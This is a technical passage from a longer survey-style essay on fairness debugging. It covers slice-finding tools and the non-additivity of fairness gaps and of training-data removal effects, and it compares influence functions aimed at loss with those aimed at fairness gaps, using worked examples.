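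Pruning made a large difference in the experiments. Sagadeeva and Boehm duplicated the rows and columns of a table of 397 salary records, and on this larger table a version without pruning or removal of duplicate candidates ran out of memory after four levels. With pruning, the search took at most 68 seconds on the Adult census data, even with no limit on the number of conditions. On 192 million rows of advertising data, the search reached slices with six conditions in 42 minutes on a cluster. Three other datasets contained so many large slices that Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions. In two of these datasets, correlated features produced the many large slices.

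### Slice Finder does not depend on additivity

Slice Finder, the older tool, has no comparable bound. As *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* describes, it compares the average loss L on a slice S with the average loss on the rest of the data, S′, and computes an effect size

φ = √2 · (L(S) − L(S′)) / √(v_S + v_S′),

where v_S and v_S′ are the variances of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation. For a model of census incomes, the log loss is 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, which gives the slice "male" an effect size of 0.28. A slice must also pass Welch's t-test, a significance test that allows for unequal sizes and variances. Since some of the many slices will pass by luck, the tool also controls the rate of false discoveries.

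Once a slice passes, Slice Finder reports it and does not search its subsets. This rule keeps the descriptions short, but it does not follow from the additivity of loss, and some subsets may have much higher loss than the whole slice. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis showed this in *Looking for Trouble* with 50,000 artificial records that had ten yes-or-no features, a to j. They placed errors only where a, b and c were equal. With default settings and slices of up to three conditions, Slice Finder returned six slices with two conditions, such as "a = 0 and b = 0", and never reached the two three-condition slices that contained the errors. It found them after the experimenters raised the effect size threshold.

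The claim that slice finders depend on additive errors therefore fits SliceLine's pruning much better than Slice Finder's.

### A large gap inside two slices with none

SliceLine's argument fails for a gap because contributions to a gap can be positive or negative. With the weights for the whole evaluation set, each loan to an older applicant adds 0.83 points to the lender's demographic parity gap, and each loan to a younger one subtracts 1.25. Suppose 60 of the 100 renters are older and 40 are younger, and the model approves 55 of the older renters and 36 of the younger ones. Together the renters contribute 45.8 − 45.0 = 0.8 points, but the smaller slice "renting and aged 45 or over" contributes 45.8.

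Slices can also have equal rates while their intersections have very different ones. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example like the earlier one of older men and younger women. Race (black or white) and gender (male or female) are independent and evenly split, and a classifier gives the favourable prediction only to black men and white women. It therefore favours half of each race and half of each gender, but every black man and no black woman. Someone who checked race and gender separately would find no disparity, and so would have no reason to check the intersections.

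Here each slice is a group, which Kearns and colleagues compare with the whole population. A gap between two fixed groups can be hidden in the same way. Suppose we add a third independent and evenly split feature, living in the north or the south, and the classifier reverses all its decisions in the south. The gap between men and women is now zero among black people, because the classifier favours black men in the north and black women in the south. The gap is also zero among northerners, but it is 100 points among black northerners. With ten such features, the gap between men and women would stay at zero until a slice fixed all nine others.

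Real data are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, but milder versions occur. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments by Kearns and colleagues in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often equalised the rates for each attribute separately but left substantial disparities at their intersections.

Parent slices can hide differences in average error in the same way. If everyone in the example had defaulted, every favourable prediction would be an error, and the error rate would be 50% in each parent and either 0% or 100% in each child. In the same paper, Kearns and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no algorithm can check every conjunction of yes-or-no attributes for disparities in approval rate in polynomial time on all data. When everyone has defaulted, the approval rate is the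 error rate, so finding a slice with an unusual error rate must be equally hard in the worst case. SliceLine's advantage over brute force depends on the data and the score.

### What counts can rule out

The numbers of approvals and refusals in each group of a slice limit the gaps inside it, even though the slice's own gap does not. Like total error, these counts can never increase from a slice to the smaller slices below it in the lattice.

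Let a slice contain A₁ approved members of group 1 and R₀ refused members of group 0. Suppose the search considers only slices with at least m people from each group, and let T be any such slice inside the first one. T has at most A₁ approvals among at least m members of group 1, so group 1's approval rate in T is at most A₁/m, and of course at most 1. Likewise, group 0's refusal rate is at most R₀/m and at most 1. The gap equals group 1's approval rate plus group 0's refusal rate minus 1. Therefore

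gap(T) ≤ min(1, A₁/m) + min(1, R₀/m) − 1.

Swapping the groups gives the bound for gaps in the other direction. If T has several parents, the search can use the smallest value of each count among them. The same argument works for the equal opportunity gap with counts of applicants who repaid, and for the predictive parity gap with counts of loans, as long as the minimum m applies to those people.

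Among the renters, the model approved 55 older applicants and refused only 4 younger ones. With m = 20, no qualifying slice inside "renting" can favour older applicants by more than 1 + 4/20 − 1, or 20 points. Such a slice can favour younger applicants by at most 25 points, because the model refused only 5 older renters. A search for gaps larger than the lender's overall 25 points can therefore skip everything inside "renting".

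For applicants who do not rent, however, the bound rules out nothing. They include 35 approved and 25 refused older applicants, and 4 approved and 36 refused younger ones, a gap of 48 points. Since 35 and 36 are both above 20, the bound on gaps in favour of older applicants is 100 points. No better bound is possible from these counts alone, because one could pick 20 approved older applicants and 20 refused younger ones, though there may be no slice that contains exactly those people.

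How often the bound helps depends mostly on how rare one of the outcomes is. Suppose the two groups are the same size in every slice, m is 1% of the dataset, and the search is for gaps above 25 points. If the model approves half of each group, the bound can prune only below slices with 2% to 2.5% of the data, since smaller slices are too small to qualify. If it approves 5% of each group, the bound can prune below any slice with up to 10% of the data. The bound usually can't prune below large slices near the top of the lattice, where pruning would save the most work.

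A measure that takes size into account is easier to bound. Kearns and colleagues multiply a slice's share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate b. This is the same as

|Σ_{i ∈ S} (ŷᵢ − b)| / n,

which is the absolute value of a sum over people. The lender approves 65% of applicants, so each approval adds 0.35/200 to the sum and each refusal subtracts 0.65/200. "Renting" contains only 9 refusals. On this measure, no slice inside it can fall below the average by more than 9 × 0.65/200, or 2.9 points, whatever its size. The search has to keep the positive and negative terms separate, which SliceLine does not need to do with errors, but otherwise the reasoning is the same.

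### Counting every large slice

In practice, tools that search for differences in rates mostly do not use such bounds. DivExplorer, which Pastor and colleagues present in *Looking for Trouble*, prunes slices only by size, so it finds every slice that meets a minimum support. While Apriori or a faster equivalent counts the records in each slice, DivExplorer also counts how many have the outcome of interest, how many do not, and how many are irrelevant to the rate. The slice's rate comes from these counts, and its divergence is that rate minus the rate in the whole dataset.

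Pastor and colleagues apply it to COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with commercial risk scores for reoffending. Overall, 8.8% of the people who did not reoffend had received a high-risk score. Among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three earlier offences, who make up 13% of the data, the figure was 30.8%. Adding a condition can also reduce a divergence. The figure for all African-American men was 6.2 percentage points above the overall rate, but for those with no earlier offences it was only 0.9 points above.

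The same output can be used to calculate gaps between protected groups. "Renting and male" and "renting and female" are both slices, so if both meet the minimum support, subtracting one approval rate from the other gives the gap between men and women among renters. This works even though gaps do not add up, because the tool never infers one slice's gap from another's.

The extra counts also add little computing time. With a minimum support of 1%, DivExplorer took less than 20 seconds on five of six datasets. It took up to 150 seconds on German Credit, where 1% is only ten people and very many slices qualify. Computing the divergences and their statistical significance took less than 7% as long as finding the slices.

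Later versions keep the same design. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, store a sum and a count for each slice, which extends the method to rankings and other numerical outcomes. They report that 100,000 slices take about a dozen seconds. Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery*, search both broad and narrow ranges of features such as age. Because this adds candidates, they offer an optional shortcut for continuous features, which combines only conditions that individually push the rate in the same direction. In their experiments, the shortcut usually found the same maximum divergence as the full search, or one very close to it. But it could miss a pattern like the one in Kearns and colleagues' example if the pattern involved age and income, because each condition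 would have almost no effect alone and chance could give the two opposite signs.

*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) points out that Slice Finder and SliceLine accept only measures that are averages over individual records. AutoSlicer counts true and false positives in each slice, for example, so it can also compare precision, the rate behind the predictive parity gap. It skips small slices and, like Slice Finder, does not search within a slice that is already significant. On census data, with accuracy as the measure, these two rules cut the slices it evaluated from 63,861 to 29,079 and roughly halved the computing time.

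In *Fairpriori*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2024) also build the counting into Apriori, with one count for the numerator of a rate and one for the denominator. They tested the tool on hospital records of 101,762 diabetes cases with 20 attributes. With a minimum support of 10% and at most three conditions, there were 2,783 slices. Fairpriori took 29 seconds to measure demographic parity in all of them, while TestSGD, an earlier tool that estimates the rates by sampling, took 59 minutes. For a different measure, Kearns and colleagues' auditing method took 17 seconds and Fairpriori took 27. However, the auditing method returns one group that it judges to be badly affected, without a simple description of who they are, rather than a list of every slice.

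Fairpriori's speed is useful, but the idea was not new, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with DivExplorer. Two of its four measures are also equivalent. It calculates "predictive equality" by dividing false positives by all positive predictions, which gives one minus its figure for predictive parity. A false positive rate would instead divide by all people whose true label is negative. Fairpriori's default minimum support of 50% is also too high for most intersections. On COMPAS, the default search returned only single conditions, and African-American men appeared as a slice only after Zhou and colleagues lowered the threshold to 25%.

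### Errors in a slice and the data that caused them

Pradhan and colleagues' other objection to slice finders is that a slice with many errors did not necessarily cause them. This objection applies to DivExplorer and Fairpriori as much as to SliceLine, because all of these tools describe how one trained model behaves on a fixed set of records.

A user study in *Looking for Trouble* might seem to answer this objection. Pastor and colleagues took COMPAS training data and changed the recorded outcome to "reoffended" for everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge. They trained a neural network on the altered data and tested it on unaltered data. They then asked 35 computer science students to name the five slices that the errors affected most. Among students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the altered slice or one of its two conditions, compared with 20% of those who saw only examples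 of correct and incorrect predictions.

In this experiment, the errors could be traced to their cause because the altered training records matched the description of the people they harmed, and because the test labels were correct. Neither condition is guaranteed in other data. In the Adult data, the evaluation records also list household incomes for married people, so the predictions of a model that learned from this mistake will match the labels for many married men. The responsible records could then belong to a slice with a low error rate, which a search for high loss would miss.

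False records can also harm people other than those they describe. Suppose a lender's training data wrongly list many older renters as defaulters, and its model uses a single weight for renting at every age. The false records push that weight down, and the model starts refusing younger renters who would have repaid. A slice finder would correctly report a high error rate for younger renters, but their training records are accurate. Deleting those records would remove good evidence that renters repay and probably make the errors worse.

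A slice may also have a high error rate because its outcomes are hard to predict, in which case no training record is at fault. Counts from a single model cannot distinguish these cases, no matter how many a tool keeps. Telling them apart requires changing the training data and seeing how the model's predictions change.

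## Training data: removal effects do not add up for any measure

The effects of removing separate sets of training records generally do not add up to the effect of removing them all at once. This is true of accuracy and loss as well as fairness gaps, although fairness debugging papers present it as peculiar to fairness gaps.

### Two batches that matter only together

A simple classifier might sort people into cells by their features and predict the majority training label in each cell. In this example, one cell contains everyone in group 0 and nobody else. It has 5 training records with favourable labels and two batches of 6 records each with unfavourable labels, perhaps from two branches that wrongly recorded repaid loans as defaults. The model refuses everyone in group 0 and approves everyone in group 1. In the evaluation data, the groups are equally large and everyone's true label is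 favourable.

| Training data | Favourable and unfavourable labels in the cell | Decision for group 0 | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy | Log loss per member of group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 5 and 12 | Refuse | 1 | 50% | 1.22 |
| Without the first batch | 5 and 6 | Refuse | 1 | 50% | 0.79 |
| Without the second batch | 5 and 6 | Refuse | 1 | 50% | 0.79 |
| Without both batches | 5 and 0 | Approve | 0 | 100% | 0 |

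Deleting either batch alone changes neither the gap nor accuracy, but deleting both lowers the gap from 1 to 0 and raises accuracy by 50 percentage points.

The log loss column is for a model whose predicted probability is the share of favourable labels in the cell, initially 5/17. Log loss changes with every deletion, but its changes do not add up either. Deleting each batch on its own lowers it by amounts that sum to 0.87, while deleting both together lowers it by 1.22. The sudden flip of a majority vote is therefore not the only reason that removal effects fail to add up.

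Batches can also overlap in their effects. If there are two batches of 3 and the cell starts with 5 favourable and 6 unfavourable labels, removing either batch flips the prediction, and removing the other as well has no further effect. Removing either batch alone changes the gap by −1, and removing both also changes it by −1, not −2.

In the original example, deleting any one record, or any six, leaves every prediction unchanged. A tool that ranked the 17 records by the effect of deleting each one would score them all zero, even though 12 of them cause the whole gap.

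### Accuracy and gaps depend on the same predictions

For two disjoint training subsets S and T, define their interaction as

I(S, T) = Δ(S ∪ T) − Δ(S) − Δ(T).

The interaction between two parts of the training data is zero if their removal effects add up. With the evaluation data fixed, accuracy and the signed demographic parity gap are each a weighted sum of the model's yes-or-no predictions, plus a constant. For accuracy, the weight is 1/n for people whose true label is favourable and −1/n for everyone else. The interaction in either measure is therefore a weighted sum of the interactions in the individual predictions. If removal effects added up for every prediction, they would add up for both measures. Otherwise, they add up for a measure only if its weights make the interactions cancel.

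Such a coincidence can make removal effects add up for either measure. If the cell contained everyone from both groups, the gap would be 0 before and after every deletion, so its removal effects would add up, but accuracy would still jump from 0 to 100% only after both deletions. If the cell contained only group 0 and half of its members had unfavourable true labels, accuracy would never change, but the gap would still fall from 1 to 0.

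On evaluation data, accuracy is additive, at least when measured by counting errors, while fairness is not. The effects of removing training data are not additive for either. Surve and Pradhan are right that they cannot infer a slice's contribution to bias from the contributions of the two broader slices that formed it, but someone searching for the slices that most reduce a model's accuracy would have the same problem.

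Removal effects do not add up even though the training loss is a sum with one term per record. After a deletion, the learning algorithm finds a new minimum, whose position is not a sum over records. In the example, the label counts add up, but the prediction depends on which count is larger.

### An exact formula for linear regression

Linear regression has no sudden flips, and the effect of deleting any set of records has an exact formula. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses linear regression to study the *most influential subset problem*, which is to find at most k training records whose removal raises a chosen quantity the most. The paper analyzes the case where that quantity is the prediction for one test point.

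The model predicts xᵀθ, where x lists a person's features, starting with a 1 for the intercept, and the weights θ minimise the total squared error. Let X be the table of training features, with one row per record, and let N = XᵀX. For a set S of records, let X_S be its rows and r_S the list of its errors (prediction minus label). Deleting S changes the prediction for a test point x by

Δ(S) = xᵀN⁻¹X_Sᵀ (I − M_S)⁻¹ r_S, where M_S = X_S N⁻¹X_Sᵀ

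and I is the identity matrix. Without the factor (I − M_S)⁻¹, this would be a simple sum over the deleted records.

M_S has one row and one column for each deleted record. Each diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is a *leverage*, which is how much the model's prediction for record i rises when that record's own label rises by 1. Leverage is high for records with unusual features, because few other records constrain the fitted line there. Each off-diagonal entry hᵢⱼ is a *cross-leverage*, which is how much the prediction for record i rises when the label of record j rises by 1. It tends to be positive for similar records and negative for records at opposite ends of the data.

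For two records with individual effects Δᵢ and Δⱼ, the formula becomes

Δ({i, j}) = [(1 − hᵢᵢ)(1 − hⱼⱼ)(Δᵢ + Δⱼ) + hᵢⱼ · xᵀN⁻¹(xᵢrⱼ + xⱼrᵢ)] / [(1 − hᵢᵢ)(1 − hⱼⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²].

If the cross-leverage is zero, this reduces to Δᵢ + Δⱼ, so the effects add up. Otherwise hᵢⱼ² shrinks the denominator, which enlarges the joint effect, and the second term in the numerator can raise or lower that effect. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) gives a closed form that also covers ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

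The same formula works for some fairness gaps. One example is the average predicted score of older applicants minus that of younger ones, which is a demographic parity gap in scores instead of decisions. This gap equals (x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀθ, where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the average features of older and younger applicants, so the formula applies with x̄₁ − x̄₀ in place of x.

Squared error has a second source of interaction. Suppose a prediction is 1 unit too high, deleting either of two records would raise it by 0.1, and deleting both would raise it by exactly 0.2. Each deletion alone adds 0.21 to the squared error, but deleting both adds 0.44 rather than 0.42. In this model, then, the gap in average scores has a simpler relation to the training data than squared error does.

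### Amplification and cancellation

Hu and colleagues use *amplification* for cases where the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the individual effects. The clearest case is a set of c identical copies of one record, each with leverage h. Deleting all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of deleting one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4, this is 2 × 0.6 / 0.2, or six times the single effect, whereas adding up the individual effects would give twice. While one copy remains, it holds the fitted line close to its label, so deleting the other changes little.

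| Leverage of each copy | Effect of deleting 2 copies, relative to 1 | Effect of deleting 10 copies, relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 2.11 | 19 |
| 0.09 | 2.22 | 91 |
| 0.40 | 6 | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because the copies' total leverage, ch, must stay below 1 for the remaining data to determine the model. As the total approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. The leverages of all training records sum to the number of weights in θ, so with 1,000 records and 20 weights they average 0.02. Amplification is negligible for two ordinary records, but 20 identical records of average leverage have a joint effect 1.6 times the sum of their individual effects. This amplification matters because fairness debugging tools delete whole slices of records from similar people. The ratio does not depend on the test point, so it is the same for the gap in average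 scores.

*Cancellation* is the opposite case, in which deleting a set has less effect than deleting only part of it. Suppose a straight line predicts a score from one feature. Nine training records have a feature value of −2 and nine have +2, all with a score of 0. Two faulty records, with feature values of −10 and +10, each have a score of −100. They pull down both ends of the line equally, so it is level and predicts −10 for everyone.

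For a person whose feature value is −1, deleting only the faulty record at −10 raises the prediction by 13.4 points, because the record at +10 then tilts the line. Deleting only the record at +10 raises the prediction by 2.0 points. Deleting both raises it by 10 points, because the line is then level at 0 again. The individual effects sum to 15.5 points, and the joint effect is smaller than that of deleting the first record alone.

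Both phenomena mislead a *greedy* search, which ranks records by individual effect and takes the top k with positive effects. In the example, it would take both faulty records, although deleting only the one at −10 raises the prediction more. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even if every individual effect is exact. Their theorems concern data whose labels follow a linear rule perfectly, apart from errors in two records or two sets of copies:

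- If there are c copies of each of two records with different leverages, some choice of errors and test point makes greedy selection miss the best set of size c, because of amplification.
- If two records have any cross-leverage at all, some choice makes it miss the best set of at most two, because of cancellation.

These theorems prove only that the failure can happen. Hu and colleagues choose the errors and the test point to produce it, so the theorems do not show how often it happens in real data.

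### Recalculating after every deletion

One remedy is to delete the most influential record, refit the model, recalculate every other record's effect, and repeat. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed this *adaptive greedy* method for linear regression in 2021. In the example with the tilted line, it first deletes the record at −10. The record at +10 now has an effect of −3.4, so the method keeps it and deletes one of the ordinary records at −2. The total rise is 14.2, the largest possible for any pair. Hu and colleagues prove that the method finds the best set of at most two records in their cancellation setting if that set includes the most influential single record.

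Without that condition, the first step can be a mistake that the method never corrects. Suppose two identical A records each have a leverage of 0.4 and an individual effect of 1, two identical B records each have a leverage of 0.1 and an individual effect of 2, and there is no cross-leverage between A and B. The formula for copies gives an effect of 6 for deleting both A records and 4.5 for deleting both B records. The adaptive method deletes a B record first, after which the other B record has an effect of 2.5 and each A record still has an effect of 1. It therefore deletes the second B record, even though deleting the two A records would have had a larger effect.

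Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive method with ordinary greedy selection in three settings:

| Task | Data | Model | Time for the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | 1,030 records, 8 features | Linear regression | Under 20 seconds |
| Two classes of simulated waveforms | 3,254 records, 21 features | Logistic regression | 2 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 5,000 training images | Neural network with one hidden layer | About 28 hours |

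Each test used 50 held-out points. In all three settings and at every set size tested, the adaptive method had a larger average effect, and it did better on more test points than it did worse. Another test used a dataset of 1,000 records with two clusters of 50 faulty records that pulled the model in opposite directions. The two methods performed about equally up to 50 deletions, but beyond that the adaptive method was clearly better.

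The neural network took 28 hours even with shortcuts. Training is random, so Hu and colleagues averaged five models, and a full evaluation would have required about 10,000 retrainings. To save time, they deleted five images per step and started each retraining from the previous model, which cut training from 30 passes through the data to 8. Each step still took about 200 seconds per test image.

In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, which appeared at about the same time, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) ask whether deleting less than 1% of the data can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. In their data on the activity of two genes in 65,539 mouse cells, the fitted slope between the genes is 0.536. The adaptive method found 172 cells whose removal makes the slope slightly negative. Adding up exact individual effects failed to find a set that reverses the sign, even when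 up to 656 cells could be deleted. In a sample of 340 houses from Ames, Iowa, deleting three particular houses reverses the sign of the estimated effect of pool area on price, and again only the adaptive method found them.

Huang and colleagues also prove that two outliers can hide each other completely, an effect statisticians have long called *masking*. As two nearby points move further from the rest of the data, the sum of their exact individual effects on the slope tends to zero, while their joint effect tends to a fixed value that is usually not zero.

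The adaptive method passed every test in that study. This is compatible with the failures that Hu and colleagues prove, because Huang and colleagues count it as a success if a method finds any small set that reverses the sign, even if it is not the best one. They could make the method fail only with artificial data. The method is also fast enough to be practical for linear regression. On 75,000 simulated records with 50 features, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for adding up exact individual effects.

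In many real regressions, recalculating effects as records are removed makes little difference. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) examined 14 regressions from three published economics studies. It compared how many deletions were needed to reverse the main result using an additive method, which sums approximate individual effects, and an adaptive method, which recalculates them. In ten of the 14, both methods needed the same number. The largest relative difference was in a study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, where the adaptive method needed 110 deletions out of 3,895 records and the additive method needed 136.

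### The difficulty of exact search

Neither method is guaranteed to find the best set, and checking every set is rarely possible. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 records out of 100. Evaluating them all at a microsecond each would take about 200 days.

Theory suggests that no shortcut works for all data. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) study the smallest number of deletions that brings a regression coefficient to zero, where a deletion can also remove a fraction of a record. Their exact algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of records n when the number of features d is fixed, but the exponent grows as d³. They also prove that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact algorithm runs in time n^o(d), so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. Hu and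 colleagues point to a related problem, *robust regression*, which involves choosing which records to ignore so that the model fits the rest as well as possible. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (2022) proves that this problem is NP-hard.

When an exact search is infeasible, it may still be possible to prove a lower bound on how many records must be removed to reverse a result. For the study of dictatorships, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that removing 0.7% or less of the records cannot reverse the result. The smallest set found so far whose removal does reverse it contains 2.8% of the records, so the true minimum is between these two figures.

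One important special case is easy. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, study a single coefficient, such as the effect of a treatment, after adjusting the data for all other features and keeping those adjustments fixed. Deleting a set S then changes the coefficient by

(sum of wᵢ over S) / (T − sum of cᵢ over S),

where wᵢ and cᵢ are fixed numbers for each record and T is the total of all the cᵢ. The ratio is not additive, but its numerator and denominator come from sums that are, much as a demographic parity gap comes from counts of people and approvals. This allows an exact search without checking every set. The algorithm guesses the largest achievable ratio η, gives each record the score wᵢ + ηcᵢ, takes the k highest scores, and uses the ratio for that set as its next guess. When the set stops changing, it is the best one. In tests with up to a million records,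 the algorithm needed at most six rounds, and finding the best 100,000 of a million took less than 0.2 seconds.

Konrad and Kuschnig applied it to seven randomised trials of small loans to poor households. The best set of k + 1 records often did not contain the best set of k, so a method that never restores a deleted record cannot find both. In most of their data, the adaptive method still achieved nearly the largest possible effect, though often with different records. In the Mongolia trial, however, the best set for lowering the estimated effect of the loans changed sharply at one set size, and the adaptive method fell increasingly short of the largest possible effect.

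### Interactions in the loss of larger models

Research from 2026 has moved from linear regression to neural networks, and much of it measures loss or accuracy. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the usual estimates of a group's effect on held-out loss add up only because they are first-order approximations, while the exact effects of retraining do not. They add a term for each pair of records, based on how similarly the two records affect the loss. They then deleted groups of similar records, retrained the models and compared the true changes in loss with the estimates. The pairwise term improved the rank correlation between the two in all six combinations of dataset and model, by as much as 0.67.

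They also used the estimates to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Each method selected 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. The model's average score was 57.3 with the method that added up individual effects, 63.0 with random selection, and 66.9 with the method that included the pairwise term. The additive method did worse than random selection because it kept selecting examples that resembled each other.

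Heo and colleagues found that similar examples are worth less together than the sum of their individual values. This is compatible with the amplification result because they were adding data rather than deleting it. In the two-batch example, if a cell starts with only the 5 favourable labels, adding the first batch changes its prediction and adding the second has no further effect. If the cell starts with the full data, deleting one batch has no effect, but deleting the second as well changes the prediction.

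*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Suppose a model can answer a question only if its training data include three particular facts, so that each fact is useless without the others. If several sources contain the same fact, deleting them changes nothing until the last one is gone. Accuracy in such a task depends on products of terms rather than a sum.

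Heidari and colleagues tested this with 24 groups of training data, training a separate neural network on each of many combinations. After 1,024 combinations, a predictor that gave every group a fixed contribution had a normalised squared error of 0.67 on new combinations, while the best predictor with interactions had an error of 0.07. They had designed that task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a language model on factual associations, a more typical use, a predictor with fixed contributions explained 58% of the variation in results and one with interactions explained 67%.

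Additive estimates may also be good enough when only the order of the groups matters. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites earlier findings that such estimates can rank groups almost correctly even when they are far off on the size of each group's effect. A ranking might be enough to decide which records an annotator should check first, but not to predict how much of a gap would remain after deleting those records.

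## Influence functions aimed at loss and at fairness

The true effects of removing individual training records do not add up to the effect of removing them together, but the most common estimates do. An influence function, which uses gradients instead of retraining, estimates the effect of removing a set of records by adding up its estimates for the individual records. This holds for both loss and fairness gaps, so if loss-based methods fail to find the data behind a gap, additivity is not the reason.

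### Estimating the effect of one record

Suppose training minimises the total loss J(θ) = ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ), and the minimum is at θ̂. The gradient of J is zero there. Now give one record z a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1. The objective becomes J(θ) + εℓ(z, θ), and its minimum moves to some θ(ε), where the new gradient is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives

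Hθ′(0) + g_z = 0, so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹g_z.

g_z is the gradient of the record's loss at θ̂. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply the total loss curves around its minimum. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a small gradient can move the parameters a long way.

Deleting the record means setting ε to −1. The influence function assumes that the parameters keep moving at their initial rate all the way there, so they change by about H⁻¹g_z. For a measure F, such as held-out loss, the chain rule then gives the estimated removal effect

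δ(z) = ∇F(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹g_z.

The derivation requires the training loss to be twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that H has an inverse, and the measure F to be differentiable. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights meets the condition on the loss. Neural networks generally do not, so researchers add a constant to the diagonal of H or apply the method only to the last layer.

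In the earlier example with two faulty batches, the model gave everyone in group 0 a probability of 5/17, or 0.294, because their cell had 5 favourable and 12 unfavourable training labels. Let the cell's parameter be the log-odds of that probability. Each unfavourable record has a gradient of 0.294, and H is 17 × 0.294 × 0.706 = 3.53, so deleting one should raise the log-odds by 0.294 / 3.53 = 0.083. Near this point, the probability rises by 0.208 per unit of log-odds, so it should rise by 0.017. Group 1 is in other cells, so its scores stay the same, and the gap between the groups' average scores should fall by 0.017.

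| Records deleted | Estimated change in the score gap | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| One unfavourable record | −0.017 | −0.018 |
| First batch of 6 | −0.104 | −0.160 |
| Second batch of 6 | −0.104 | −0.160 |
| Both batches | −0.208 | −0.706 |

The estimates for the two batches add up exactly, unlike the actual changes. The estimate for both batches together is less than a third of the true effect. The estimates still rank the records correctly, with negative values for all 12 faulty records and positive values for the 5 favourable ones, even though deleting any one record would leave every decision unchanged.

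### Additive estimates for any fixed measure

For a subset S, the estimated change in the parameters is H⁻¹ times the sum of its records' gradients. The estimated change in F is therefore

∇F(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹ Σ_{z ∈ S} g_z = Σ_{z ∈ S} δ(z).

F appears only through its gradient, which is a single vector, so F can be an average over the evaluation data, a difference between two averages, or something more complicated. The bank's gap was 0 in each branch and 36 points overall, but a smoothed version of the overall gap still has a gradient. Predictive parity can also be smoothed by replacing each group's share of approved applicants who repaid with Σyp / Σp, where p is an applicant's predicted probability of repayment. This ratio is not linear in the predictions, but its first-order influences still add up over training records.

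A measure can therefore have additive first-order influences over training data even if the measure itself is not additive over evaluation data. Hu and colleagues state that these influences are additive for any differentiable target. Li and Liu (2022) apply this property to fairness in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*. They attribute it to the additivity of the fairness measure, but the derivation does not require the measure to be additive.

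There is an exception. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, also consider the *self-loss*, which is the total loss on the removed records themselves. The target then changes with the subset, and its gradient is the sum of g_z over S. For two records i and j, the estimate is

gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ + gⱼᵀH⁻¹gⱼ + 2gᵢᵀH⁻¹gⱼ.

The last term depends on both records together. If the two records are identical, the estimate for both is four times the estimate for one. A fairness gap would have a similar problem if an analyst measured it only on the training records left after each deletion, because each deletion would also change the data used to measure the gap.

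Additivity also reduces the computation needed. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, first compute the vector H⁻¹∇F(θ̂), which is the same for every training record. Each record's influence is the dot product of that vector with the record's gradient. For 1,000 records, this means solving one linear system and computing 1,000 dot products. The estimate for any subset is the sum of its records' influences.

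### Why loss is the wrong target

Changing an influence function's target from loss to a fairness gap only requires replacing ∇F. The two versions can rank the same records very differently.

As the lender's data showed, a classifier that makes no errors can still have a demographic parity gap. In the Adult data, that gap would be about 20 points, because about 31% of men and 11% of women with complete records earn more than $50,000. A slice finder would find no errors. Any change to the classifier's decisions would introduce errors, so every removal of training data that narrowed the gap would also reduce accuracy. A method that looked for data whose removal improves accuracy would reject all such removals. This does not apply to equal opportunity or predictive parity, because a perfect classifier has no gap in either.

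A second example does not depend on base rates. Suppose 80% of the evaluation data come from group 1 and 20% from group 0. Removing some training subset raises group 1's average loss by 0.01 and lowers group 0's by 0.04. The change in overall loss is 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0, so a method aimed at loss would give the subset a score of zero. But the gap between the two groups' losses changes by 0.05. If group 0 had the higher loss to begin with, this is a substantial improvement. The change in overall loss is a weighted sum of the two groups' changes, while the change in the gap is their difference, so neither determines the other.

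Recording each group's loss separately would solve this problem for a gap in loss, but not for demographic parity. The lender's classifier approved 18 older applicants who defaulted and refused 8 who repaid. Suppose that after a removal, the new model refuses 10 of those 18 defaulters and 10 more older applicants who repaid. It still makes 26 errors on older applicants and 42 in total, but it approves 70 older applicants instead of 90, so the demographic parity gap falls from 25 points to 8.3.

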